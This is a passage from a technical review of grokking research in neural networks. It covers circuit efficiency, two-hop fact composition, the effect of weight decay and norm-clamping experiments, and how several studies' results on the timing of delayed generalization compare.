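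Training on more two-hop facts does not make up for the missing copy. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes an experiment with 5,000 single facts that increased the number of two-hop training sentences from 10,000 to 20,000. The baseline networks became more accurate on new chains when they had already seen the component facts in other chains, but not when they had seen those facts only singly.

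The problem disappears when the two lookups don't depend on each other. In a second task, Wang and colleagues had transformers compare two entities, for instance by age. The networks again grokked, and they also handled facts they had seen only in isolation. They looked up both ages in parallel in the lower layers, so one stored copy of each fact was enough.

### Raising the ratio in real questions

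Real collections of facts contain few chains. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) worked with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of Wikipedia-based questions that require combining facts. The dataset has only about one combined fact for every two single ones. They also show that in a large random network of facts, the ratio of two-hop to single facts can't exceed the average number of facts per entity, which is usually small in real data.

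They therefore used a language model to generate more facts and questions, some of them false. This raised the ratio to 8 for comparisons, such as whether two places are in the same country, and to 6.25 for chains. They then trained a small transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps.

| Type of question | Facts seen in training questions | Facts seen only singly | Facts seen only singly, without added data |
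|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Chain | 93% | 7% | 3% |

Accuracy jumped late in training on comparisons but not on chains of facts seen only individually. Abramov and colleagues suggest that chains may need more or better-targeted data. Wang and colleagues' results point to a different cause, because a network that needs a second copy of each fact would fail this way at any ratio.

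The experiment supports adding combined facts as a practical method, but it can't show that the ratio matters more than the amount of data. For comparisons, the training set grew from 120 single facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, which greatly increased both the ratio and the amount of data.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained transformers on chains of two, three and four facts. The amount of training data needed grew exponentially with chain length. Starting with easier examples reduced this requirement but did not remove it.

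### Grokking without the expected circuit

A late rise in accuracy suggests that a network has switched to a generalizing circuit, but it doesn't show which one. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in transformers whose layers share parameters, using the same kind of invented world. They tested the network on chains of the 2,000 facts it had seen only individually. In an ordinary run, the network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps it began to produce the right bridge entity for these chains, but it didn't reliably use the bridge to find the answer until after about a million steps.

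They then added training chains that used the 2,000 facts as first steps and as second steps, always paired with ordinary facts, so that the network was trained to chain them about as often as the ordinary ones. Within 300,000 training steps, every correct answer on the test chains went through the right bridge entity. The generalizing circuit had formed without the long delay, which agrees with the circuit-efficiency explanation, in which grokking requires that circuit to form slowly.

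The results are harder to interpret when He and colleagues instead added only the chains with the 2,000 facts in second place. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but they could not read the bridge entity from the middle layers. They call this fake grokking. The network still answered new chains correctly, so it must have had a mechanism that generalized at least to those questions. It may have represented the bridge entity in a form that their method could not read, as may also have happened in Johnston and colleagues' work.

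A further test, in which He and colleagues taught their networks 2,000 new facts, supports the view that the mechanism was different. A network with the expected circuit could immediately use a new fact as the first step of a chain, though not as the second. The fake-grokking network learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. High accuracy on one kind of unseen question therefore does not guarantee that a network's mechanism will work for another kind. Because He and colleagues tested only networks with shared parameters, ordinary transformers may behave differently.

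### What an explanation of grokking is worth

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that grokking hardly ever appears in practical applications, and that explaining it is useful mainly if the explanation improves a broader theory of how deep learning works. To show that a good fit proves little, they "explain" a grokking curve by counting the primes among the network's rounded parameters. This count closely tracks test accuracy but has no other use.

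Circuit efficiency does better by this standard because it led researchers to predict ungrokking before anyone had observed it. Its extension to two-hop facts is weaker evidence of breadth, since the storage count mostly explains curves that Wang and colleagues had already measured. Applying it to ordinary language models would be harder still. Varma and colleagues point out that efficiency is less well defined there, because a circuit for spelling or arithmetic can't fit all the training data by itself.

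### In-context learning

Varma and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that efficiency explains one result closer to language models, about in-context learning, the ability to use examples in the prompt. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt included labeled examples of the character in question, and the labels never changed, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize it. The networks first learned to copy and later relied on memory, while training loss kept falling. A penalty on squared weights preserved copying, which suggested to the researchers that copying needs a smaller weight norm. Varma and colleagues proposed that copying is a generalizing circuit, which weight decay favors when the dataset is large enough. But copying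 faded again when the penalty was very strong, and a penalty on the attention layers alone did not preserve it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) then found that small transformers replace copying with a hybrid strategy, which uses memorized labels to choose among the labels in the prompt, rather than with pure memorization. The two strategies compete in the first layer but share the second, and the hybrid's slow development helps copying emerge. Copying also persisted without weight decay when the prompt contained the exact image to be labeled, probably because an exact match made copying as accurate as the hybrid. Which strategy lasts can therefore depend on how well each fits the data, whereas the two-circuit model assumes that both fit it equally well. Neither group compared the norms of the two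 mechanisms at equal logits, so the conjecture is still untested.

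## Grokking without weight decay

The circuit-efficiency explanation relies on weight decay to favor solutions with a small parameter norm, but some networks grok without it. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and neither did Doshi and colleagues when they trained a network that learned the rule while memorizing nearly all its wrong labels. Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation and accept that it is incomplete. Critics say the explanation is wrong, because in some runs without weight decay the parameter norm rises while the network learns to generalize.

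Grokking is hard to produce without weight decay in some settings. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together grokked after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 and after about 98,000 with 0.1, but never with zero. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five networks without weight decay generalized on addition modulo 31 within 15,000 epochs, while every run with a decay between 0.0001 and 0.003 did. The networks that failed might still have generalized with more training. In the first experiment, cutting weight decay tenfold made grokking take about seven times as long. At that rate, a decay of 0.01 might require some 700,000 steps, well beyond the longest runs.

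### Two networks with rising norms

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give two counterexamples in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. The first is a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons that learns addition modulo 23. They trained it on 90% of the 529 sums with plain gradient descent and squared error, which measures how far the outputs are from 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. Test loss fell well after training loss, and the parameter norm rose. They found the same curves for several other primes between 13 and 31, in agreement with *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), which studied a similar network.

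With so much of the table in the training set, a network that had only learned to treat 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 alike could answer about 86% of the test sums by looking up the swapped pair. Part of the late improvement could therefore come from learning that order doesn't matter. The second counterexample, a regression task in which the network predicts a number, avoids this problem. The input is a list of *D* random numbers **x**, and the target is ½(**β**·**x**)², half the square of one weighted sum of them. Each hidden neuron computes its own weighted sum *h* and outputs *h* + (ε/2)*h*². Training first fits the data with the linear part of the neurons. This can't work on new data because the target is purely quadratic, and test loss rises. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the neurons' weights begin to line up with **β** and test loss falls. The norm rises in this task too.

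### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues explain both cases by a change in how the network learns. As long as the parameters stay close to their starting values *w*₀, the output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each parameter. In this regime, called lazy training, those responses serve as fixed features that the random start happens to provide, and training only decides how to combine them. A large network can often fit its training set this way, but random features are poorly suited to modular addition or to a square, so it fails on new data. Later, the parameters move far enough to change the features themselves, which is called the rich regime, and the network finds features that match the task.

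On this account, grokking occurs when a network starts training in the lazy regime, its initial features suit the task badly, and it has an intermediate amount of data. In the regression task, generalizing takes on the order of *D*² examples with fixed features, but only about *D* with learned features. With an amount of data between these, a network can generalize only if it learns features. The network never generalized with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and generalized without a delay with 500.

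Kumar and colleagues tested the idea by multiplying a network's output by a constant, *s*. With a large *s*, tiny parameter changes are enough to fit the data, so the network stays lazy for longer. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which has weight decay, lowering *s* to 0.15 almost removed the delay. In other runs on that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising *s* from 0.5 to 1.4 restored it. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay speeds up grokking by pushing the network out of the lazy regime.

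Much of this is compatible with circuit efficiency. Kumar and colleagues identify the memorizing circuit with the lazy solution and agree that it comes first. Their account also offers a reason why the generalizing circuit is slow to develop, which Varma and colleagues leave unexplained. Kumar and colleagues reject only the claim that the generalizing circuit needs less norm. Something else must then explain why a network that has fitted its training data goes on to learn features. *Grokking modular arithmetic* suggests that below a certain training loss, learning the right features is the only way to reduce the loss further. Kumar and colleagues likewise describe the early fit as imperfect. If so, the generalizing solution replaces the early one because it fits the training data better. The two-circuit simulation excludes this possibility by making both circuits fit equally well.

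Later work casts doubt on a clean switch. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) separated each network's last layer from its earlier layers. On modular addition, composition of permutations and sparse parity, the earlier layers improved gradually from the start, so the networks were slowly learning features before they grokked. The last layer adapted faster and fitted itself to the training examples. They also conclude that the delayed generalization on handwritten digits, which Kumar and colleagues had cited as further evidence, comes from an unusual training setup that first degrades the network's features. Kumar and colleagues call the switch sufficient but not necessary for grokking, since the transformer with weight decay soon departs from its lazy approximation and still groks.

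### The normalized margin

Varma and colleagues reply that weight decay may not be the only thing that favors efficient circuits. They suspect that gradient descent also favors them, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. Weaker weight decay would then slow grokking but not prevent it.

The relevant theory covers homogeneous networks, whose logits grow by a factor of c^κ when every parameter grows by a factor of *c*, as in the two-circuit simulation. The exponent κ is 2 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and 3 if the neurons square their input instead. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out that norm alone can't explain how well such a network generalizes, because any set of answers that it can give at one norm is also available at every other. Only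 the proportions among the parameters matter for the answers. The normalized margin measures how good those proportions are:

normalized margin = (right logit − highest wrong logit) / ‖θ‖^κ,

taken for the training example where it is smallest. Scaling all the parameters up or down leaves it unchanged. A larger value means that the right answer leads by more at the same norm, so the normalized margin is a measure of efficiency for the network as a whole.

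Suppose a network with κ = 2 has a norm of 20 and a smallest lead of 4 while it is memorizing, and a norm of 30 and a smallest lead of 18 after it has generalized. Its normalized margin has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, although its norm has grown by half. If the later network were scaled back to a smallest lead of 4, its norm would be only about 14. The network's total norm rose because its logits grew, even though it became more efficient.

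Earlier theorems that Lyu and colleagues build on show that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends toward such solutions even without weight decay. Once a homogeneous network fits its training data, the proportions among its parameters approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin. Roughly speaking, the loss keeps falling as the logits grow, and a step of a given length raises the logits most where they need the least norm. The memorizing weights can become a smaller share of a growing total without shrinking. However, a point can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the largest possible margin, and the theorems don't directly cover transformers, whose attention layers are not homogeneous.

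The bias also acts extremely slowly. The gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the smallest lead grows only about as fast as the logarithm of training time. If a lead of 10 takes 22,000 units of time, a lead of 20 takes about 485 million. In 2023, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 40% of the sums modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.0001, the network fitted the training sums within a million steps and generalized abruptly after about ten million. Without weight decay, they had to raise the learning rate as the loss fell, and they measured time by adding up the learning rates. Test accuracy climbed from about 0% to 100% between times 10^100 and 10^10,000.

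No experiment could run that long at a constant learning rate, so the bias of plain gradient descent is too weak to explain the cross-entropy runs that grok without weight decay unless something speeds it up. The optimizer Adam might do this, because it keeps its steps at a roughly fixed size as the gradients shrink, much as the growing learning rate did for Lyu and colleagues. Noise is another source of bias. Lyu and colleagues describe a case in which random errors added to the labels slowly move a network from one perfect fit to another that generalizes better. Varma and colleagues did not work out which of these pressures favors efficient circuits, so their reply is a proposal for extending the theory.

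*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* raises a further difficulty for that proposal. Its network without weight decay generalized but later stopped generalizing, while its norm kept growing. With a weight decay of 0.01, the norm fell or leveled off and test accuracy stayed at its peak. If training without weight decay always favored the more efficient circuit, and the generalizing circuit were more efficient, the network without weight decay should have kept that circuit.

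### Comparing norms at equal outputs

The rising norms refute theories in which a network can generalize only after its norm has fallen into a suitable range. They do not necessarily refute circuit efficiency, which depends on the norms that two solutions need to produce the same training outputs. Kumar and colleagues instead compare the norm of the final solution with the network's initial norm.

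In their regression task, the difference can be calculated exactly. In a network that has learned the target perfectly, the average squared weight norm per neuron must be ‖**β**‖²/(*s*ε). At random initialization, it is *D*. Whether the norm rises or falls during training therefore depends on the experimenter's choice of *s*, ε, the size of **β** and the scale of the initial weights. The direction of the change doesn't show how large a norm the network would need to memorize the same examples.

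In this task, the constant *s* affects efficiency as well as speed. Doubling *s* halves the squared norm needed for the quadratic rule but divides the squared norm needed for a linear fit by about four. A large *s* thus makes the early, linear solution relatively more efficient, which could contribute to the poor final performance that Kumar and colleagues observed at large *s*. In a network where both circuits' logits grow with the same power of their norm, *s* would not change which circuit is more efficient.

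Kumar and colleagues' modular-addition example is harder to dismiss because it uses squared error. Under cross-entropy, the logits can grow forever, so a rising norm can always reflect rising logits. Under squared error, growth stops reducing the loss once the outputs reach their targets of 1 and 0. If the network had already matched these targets on every training sum and its norm then rose as it learned the rule, the later solution would need more norm for the same outputs and so would be less efficient. But the early fit was imperfect, so the extra norm may instead have improved that fit. Comparing the norms of a memorizing network and a generalizing one at the same low training loss would settle this, but Kumar and colleagues don't report them.

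For cross-entropy, the corresponding test would track the normalized margin of a network that groks without weight decay and compare it with that of a network trained for equally long on the same questions with random answers. A rise in the first network alone would not confirm the efficiency claim, because gradient descent tends to raise the normalized margin of a purely memorizing network too. If the generalizing network ended with the smaller normalized margin, Varma and colleagues would be wrong about that case. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published this measurement. Lyu and colleagues plot only accuracy for their run without weight decay.

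Even when the weight norm falls during grokking, the fall may be a result of generalization rather than its cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the possibility that a network first finds the general solution, which then lets its norm shrink without a loss of accuracy. Experiments that hold the norm fixed throughout training address this question more directly.

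### Learning from a grokked network

Singh and colleagues also conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking. In their experiment, a student network imitated a teacher that had grokked addition modulo 113. The student generalized from 20% of the sums modulo 107 even without weight decay, and its norm kept rising. Networks without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 iterations, with or without weight decay. Singh and colleagues infer that a teacher makes generalization possible where there is otherwise too little data for it.

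The first conclusion holds, but the rising norm is weak evidence about efficiency, because their loss function itself strongly drives the norm up. They replaced the softmax with StableMax. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit *x*. StableMax instead uses *x* + 1 if *x* is positive and 1/(1 − *x*) if it is negative. If all 106 wrong logits are zero, reducing the loss to 0.005 requires a right logit of about 10 with the softmax and about 21,000 with StableMax. Even if each wrong logit falls as far below zero as the right one rises above it, StableMax requires a right logit of about 145.

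Singh and colleagues chose StableMax to avoid rounding errors. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, once the terms for the wrong answers add up to less than about 0.00000006, adding them to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss for that example is then zero, and the example contributes almost nothing to further learning. Singh and colleagues think that weight decay helps mainly by keeping logits small enough to avoid this. But when they trained networks without a teacher on 30% of the sums, those with weight decay grokked within 15,000 iterations and those without it did not, although StableMax should have prevented the rounding problem in both. Weight decay evidently had some other effect in these runs, at least speeding up the transition.

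The student also gets more information from the teacher's probabilities than from the correct answers alone. The teacher's final answers would often be misleading, because sums modulo 113 and modulo 107 agree only when the plain sum is below 107, which is true of about half the pairs. Singh and colleagues therefore trained the student to imitate the teacher's outputs at the operator symbol, before the modulus appears in the input. These outputs may contain information about how the teacher represents the two numbers. A network trained only on the correct answers would have to learn a representation from scratch.

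Circuit efficiency could explain such help in two ways. The hints could make the generalizing circuit form faster. They could also make memorizing less efficient, because a memorizing circuit would have to store a set of probabilities for each example instead of a single answer. In that case, the critical dataset size would be lower with a teacher.

The second conclusion, about too little data, depends on how long the networks trained. Twenty percent of the sums modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples. Many of Varma and colleagues' networks eventually generalized on fewer, 1,500 to 2,050 sums modulo 113, but those runs lasted for millions of epochs. Singh and colleagues used batches of 2,048, so their 30,000 iterations were fewer than 30,000 passes through the data. With StableMax, their networks needed about 6,000 iterations to grok on a larger share of the sums. If each 1% of data removed lengthens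 training by 40–50%, as Power and colleagues measured on another task, going from 30% to 20% would multiply the time by 29 to 58, to at least 170,000 iterations. The networks without a teacher may therefore have failed because they didn't train long enough, and the experiment doesn't show that the student generalized below the critical dataset size.

### When training favors another norm

The ordinary parameter norm may also be the wrong measure. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced weight decay with other penalties, including the L1 norm and the nuclear norm. The L1 norm is the sum of the parameters' absolute values and favors sparse solutions, in which most parameters are zero. The nuclear norm is the sum of a weight matrix's singular values and favors low-rank matrices, whose rows are all combinations of a few independent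 patterns. A small network trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97 grokked with either penalty. With the L1 penalty, the network generalized even though its ordinary norm rose.

Two norms can favor different solutions. Suppose a rule uses one feature with a coefficient of 1, while a second solution fits the same training data by spreading coefficients of 0.05 over 100 features. The ordinary (L2) norm is 1 for the rule and 0.5 for the spread-out solution, so weight decay on the coefficients favors the spread-out solution. The sums of absolute values are 1 and 5, so an L1 penalty favors the rule. Notsawo and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a linear model to recover a sparse list of coefficients. The model generalized with the L1 penalty but not with weight decay alone, although with weight decay alone the test error still changed abruptly late in training, as in grokking.

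They also prove that if the penalty is weak and the network can fit its data close to where it starts, training first finds such a fit. The penalty then moves the network toward the solution it favors, which takes a time inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the penalty's strength. If that solution also generalizes, the network groks after this delay. The result holds for a broad class of penalties.

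The favored solution doesn't have to generalize. Lyu and colleagues built a dataset of 32 examples on which a network first reached 100% test accuracy and then, after much more training, fell to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. Their network represents each coefficient as a difference of squared parameters, so ordinary weight decay on the parameters acts like an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The early solution suited the data because it had a large margin relative to the L2 norm of the coefficients, but weight decay then moved the network toward a sparse solution that fit the task poorly. The structure of a network can therefore determine which norm matters, even when the penalty stays the same. Notsawo and colleagues found that extra layers can have a similar effect without any explicit penalty, because gradient descent on a deeper linear network is biased toward sparse or low-rank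 solutions.

Circuit efficiency is consistent with these results if it means the logit that a circuit produces for a given amount of whatever training penalizes. Theorem D.4 already allows for this, since it covers any L_q norm. But this broader definition could explain anything if researchers may choose the norm after seeing which solution wins. Efficiency would then mean no more than the unspecified "inductive bias" in the model by Davies and colleagues. With an explicit penalty, the norm is known in advance, but without one, researchers have to derive it from the optimizer and the network's structure before the theory predicts anything.

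Under an L1 penalty, the theory predicts that the critical dataset size could differ from the one under weight decay, because the penalty on each circuit changes, but it should still not depend on the penalty's strength. The mixture of circuits should also change. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, where κ is 1.2, weight decay leaves the memorizing circuit with an eighth of the generalizing circuit's weight. An L1 penalty has *q* = 1, which is below κ, so by the theorem the less efficient circuit should disappear. Networks that ungrok under an L1 penalty should therefore end up close to either perfect or chance accuracy, rather than at the intermediate values that Varma and colleagues observed under weight decay.

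## Holding the parameter norm fixed

Parameter norm usually falls when a network groks under weight decay. This fall could be a cause of generalization or only a by-product, and some networks generalize while their norm rises. Researchers have studied the relationship with a theory of what weight decay does once a network fits its training data, and with experiments that stop the norm from falling.

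### Lowering the norm without losing the fit

Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, argues that a network that has memorized its data stays among the solutions with zero training loss and moves through them in the direction that lowers its norm fastest. The simplest illustration is a model with two weights that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Musat trained it on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2, starting from the weights (−1, 1).

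Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. The starting weights add up to 0. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both weights equally, to about (0, 2). The training loss is now almost zero, but the model ignores the first number and doubles the second, so it outputs 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay causes nearly all the remaining change in the weights. It moves them along the line of pairs that add up to 2, from (0, 2), with a squared norm of 4, to (1, 1), with a squared norm of 2, where the model outputs 8 for 3 + 5.

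The model's answer for 3 + 5 is 4(w₁ + w₂) + (w₂ − w₁). Along this line w₁ + w₂ = 2, so the error equals the gap between the two weights. The gap shrinks at a rate proportional to the weight decay. In Musat's runs, the model fitted its example after about 10 steps but needed a few hundred to learn addition, and it took longer when the weight decay was weaker.

The solution with the smallest norm is correct here because addition treats both numbers alike. If the intended rule had been "double the second number", the model would have been right at (0, 2), and weight decay would have moved it away from the correct solution. The theory describes which solution training favors, but whether that solution generalizes depends on the task and the data.

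The main step of the proof shows that close to the zero-loss solutions, the gradient of the training loss points almost straight back toward them. The gradient therefore keeps the network near these solutions, while weight decay moves it from one to another. Musat assumes squared error, a smooth network with enough parameters to memorize the data, and a vanishingly small learning rate and weight decay. The proof does not cover cross-entropy. Weight decay must be small because it otherwise worsens the fit to the data. At 0.2, the largest value in the two-weight example, the model settles at about (0.91, 0.91) and outputs 7.3. Musat notes that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir proved a very similar result at about the same time.

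Musat also simulated these dynamics for addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation set the last layer of a two-layer network to fit the training sums exactly, and changed the first layer only to lower the total norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000, and the network's representations of the numbers formed circles, as the trigonometric method requires. The training loss was zero throughout, so this network can't have learned the rule because of an imperfect early fit, which is the explanation Kumar and colleagues had suggested.

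The theory agrees closely with circuit efficiency within its assumptions, because two solutions with zero squared error produce the same training outputs and differ only in their norm. But training changes the parameters in small steps, so the network can get stuck at a memorizing solution if every small change that preserves the fit would raise the norm.

### A clamp on the norm

If weight decay works by lowering the norm, a network might generalize only once its norm is low enough. *Omnigrok* proposed in 2022 that generalizing solutions lie near a particular norm and overfitting ones above it, so weight decay must first lower the norm of a network that starts too high. One of the paper's experiments held a transformer's norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value while the network learned addition modulo 113. Training and test accuracy then improved together, with almost no grokking.

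In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested a range of norms. They mostly used a small network without attention that learned addition modulo 59 from 40% of the sums, about 1,390. When they trained it normally, it reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of about 55. That norm varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of sums in the training set from 30% to 65%, so it looks like a threshold.

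They then repeated the training with a clamp. After the network had memorized its training sums, they rescaled all its weight matrices by a common factor at every step, so that the total norm stayed at a chosen multiple of the usual value. For each norm they trained 16 networks with different seeds:

| Held norm, relative to the usual value | Held norm | Median steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|
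| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

A few of the networks at the highest norm had not generalized when training stopped at 30,000 steps, but in longer runs with 12 seeds, all of them did. None had generalized before step 20,000, so with a shorter experiment Truong and colleagues would have concluded that a high norm prevents generalization, as they had in an earlier report.

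A finer sweep with ten norms showed that the time grows exponentially. If ρ is the held norm divided by the usual one, then

T ∝ exp(7.64·ρ)

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, with an R² of 0.994. Each additional 10% of the usual norm roughly doubles the time. At 1.30, the time is about 30% shorter than the formula predicts.

Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the moduli 31, 41, 53, 59 and 71, using 12 seeds for each norm. The network for modulus 31 did not generalize within the available time at 0.85 times its usual norm, perhaps because a norm that small can't support the solution. For the other four moduli, a single exponent of about 7.5 fits the results with an R² of 0.996. The high R² is less impressive because the fit uses five adjustable numbers for only 12 median times. Exponents fitted separately to each modulus fall steadily from 7.92 to 7.07 as the modulus rises, though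 their uncertainty ranges overlap.

Two controls suggest that the sustained norm causes the delay. Clamping at the usual norm caused essentially no delay, so the repeated rescaling is not the cause. Rescaling the weights only once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the usual norm, changed the time by at most a factor of about 1.2, because the norm soon returned to its normal course.

Truong and colleagues also argue that no strength of weight decay can reproduce the slow, high-norm runs, but their own data cast doubt on this. They compared only weight decays of 1 and above, and elsewhere they report that networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalized at a norm of about 63, the same as in the runs clamped at 1.15.

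### Efficiency at a fixed norm

These results are evidence against a fixed norm threshold, at least within the tested range. They are consistent with circuit efficiency, because at any norm the more efficient circuit produces larger logits and so a lower training loss. In the two-circuit simulation by Varma and colleagues, the norm that gives the memorizing circuit a logit of 9 would give the generalizing circuit a logit of 20.7. Switching circuits at that norm would lower the training loss from 0.014 to about 0.0000001.

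Clamping the norm also stops weight decay from favoring one circuit over the other. AdamW's weight decay multiplies all the clamped weights by the same factor, slightly below 1, and the clamp scales them back up, almost exactly canceling the decay. The pressure to lower the training loss then drives the switch. With the norm fixed, the network can lower that loss only by using the norm more efficiently. With cross-entropy, this is the same pressure toward a larger normalized margin that may explain grokking without weight decay.

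This would also explain why a higher norm causes a delay. If the memorizing circuit already has large logits, its loss is close to zero, and the gradients that would replace it are small. The size of the effect is harder to explain. In a network with three layers of weights, raising the norm by 15% raises the logits by roughly half. A right answer that led by 10 then leads by about 15, which makes the loss nearly 200 times smaller, yet the measured time to generalize only about triples. AdamW keeps its steps large when gradients are small, which may account for the difference, but nobody has derived the exponent.

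This argument is an interpretation of the experiment, and Truong and colleagues do not make it themselves. They did not measure the two circuits' logits or compare their efficiency. They observed only that, in normal training, periodic patterns form in the network's representation of the numbers while its norm is falling. Other explanations also fit, such as the account by Kumar and colleagues, which predicts a delay at high norms because larger outputs keep a network in the lazy regime for longer.

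Repeating the fixed-norm experiment on smaller datasets would be a better test of efficiency. Below the critical dataset size, the memorizing circuit produces larger logits than the generalizing circuit for the same norm, so a network with a fixed norm should keep memorizing however long it trains. If the ratio of the two circuits' norms is the same at high and low logits, the critical size should be the same at every fixed norm.

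### When layer normalization intervenes

Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed into the normalization changes its output very little. The total parameter norm therefore no longer limits the logits, and holding that norm fixed should matter much less.

Truong and colleagues compared one-layer transformers with and without layer normalization. With layer normalization, the total norm at which the network generalized varied by 15–17% depending on the amount of training data. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which produces the logits after the final normalization, was nearly constant. Clamping the norm of any one group of weights, including that matrix, delayed generalization only weakly, by at most about a factor of two.

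Without layer normalization, the effect was even stronger than in the network without attention. At 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times the usual norm, the median times were 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps. All 16 networks generalized at each norm. The exponent is about 15, with an R² of 0.999, but the line was fitted to only those three points.

These results show a limit of measuring efficiency by the total parameter norm. With layer normalization, two networks can have identical logits and very different norms because one has larger weights in places where their size doesn't affect the output. A fair comparison has to leave out such differences.

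*The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) takes the idea further by building the limit into the network. Its transformers normalize both their internal activations and the final weight matrix, and they use a fixed scale for the logits. They reached 95% test accuracy after about 2,200 epochs, roughly 13 times sooner than ordinary transformers. Their parameter norm could still change, so this method restricts the logits rather than clamping the norm.

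### How long the norm takes to fall

In ordinary training the norm is free to fall, and *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* derives the length of the delay from how fast it does. Each step of weight decay multiplies the parameters by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay. If nothing else changes the norm, the time it takes to fall from its value at memorization to its value after grokking is

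ln(‖θ_mem‖/‖θ_post‖) / (ηλ).

Under the law, the delay is proportional to this quantity. In ten runs on addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the squared norm fell from about 3,900 to about 300. Weight decay alone would take about 1,280 steps to reduce it that much, and the average delay was 1,000 steps.

The law predicted the delay less accurately when the learning rate changed. Lowering the rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 should make the delay 20 times longer if the norm ratio stays the same, but the average time to generalize rose nearly 120-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. The paper attributes the excess partly to changes in the norm at memorization and partly to noise.

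Under the law, a delay can occur only if the norm is larger at memorization than after grokking. The paper's example of a task that fails this condition is sparse parity with 20, 30 or 40 inputs. In all 15 runs, the network learned the rule no later than it fitted its training data, and its squared norm afterwards was 1.6 to 2 times larger. This is weak support for the law, because these networks never passed through a state of pure memorization whose norm could be measured. Grokking can also occur on sparse parity, as it did in the networks of Merrill and colleagues.

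The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different delays. The time a free norm takes to fall is logarithmic in the norm, while the time a network takes to generalize when its norm can't fall is exponential in the norm.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong et al., 2026) reports that none of three networks generalized when their norm was frozen after memorization, whereas all three unfrozen networks did. The clamping paper describes such failures as long delays that had not ended when training stopped. But the frozen norm was about 109, more than twice the norm of about 48 at which the unfrozen networks generalized. The clamping experiments tested norms only up to 1.3 times the usual value, so it is still unknown whether a network held at twice its usual norm would ever generalize.

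### Checks by other groups

The delay law, the freezing experiment and the clamping experiment all come from one small group, based mainly at a company in Hanoi. As of late 2026, no other group seems to have repeated the clamping experiment over a range of norms. *Omnigrok*'s earlier experiment agrees with the result at low norms. *Omnigrok* also claims that high norms prevent generalization, but its runs were of limited length and could have ended before a delayed generalization appeared.

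Other tests of the delay law have had mixed results. *Omnigrok* had already derived a similar formula and found that the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay, over a roughly hundredfold range, in transformers that learned addition modulo 113. Kataria, however, fitted exponents of −0.64 for weight decay and −0.50 for the learning rate, whereas the delay law suggests −1 for both if the norm ratio is fixed. Reducing weight decay tenfold thus made generalization take about 4 times as long, rather than 10. In the 14 runs with detailed norm measurements, the speed at which the norm fell predicted when a network would generalize, but the norm at memorization did not.

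The closest agreement comes from Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*. Kim solved the training of linear models exactly, for gradient descent with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. The analysis separates changes that affect neither training nor test predictions from those that affect only test predictions. Only changes of the latter kind matter for delayed generalization, like the slide from (0, 2) to (1, 1) in Musat's example. They take a time proportional to

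(1 − β)/(ηλ).

Kim then measured the delay on modular addition and found almost exact proportionality, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic scales. However, these networks were trained with an optimizer that, unlike AdamW, treats weight decay as part of the loss.

### AdamW does not minimize the stated loss

The efficiency argument assumes that training lowers the cross-entropy plus α·½‖θ‖². Plain gradient descent on this loss comes to rest where, for every parameter θᵢ,

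gᵢ = −αθᵢ,

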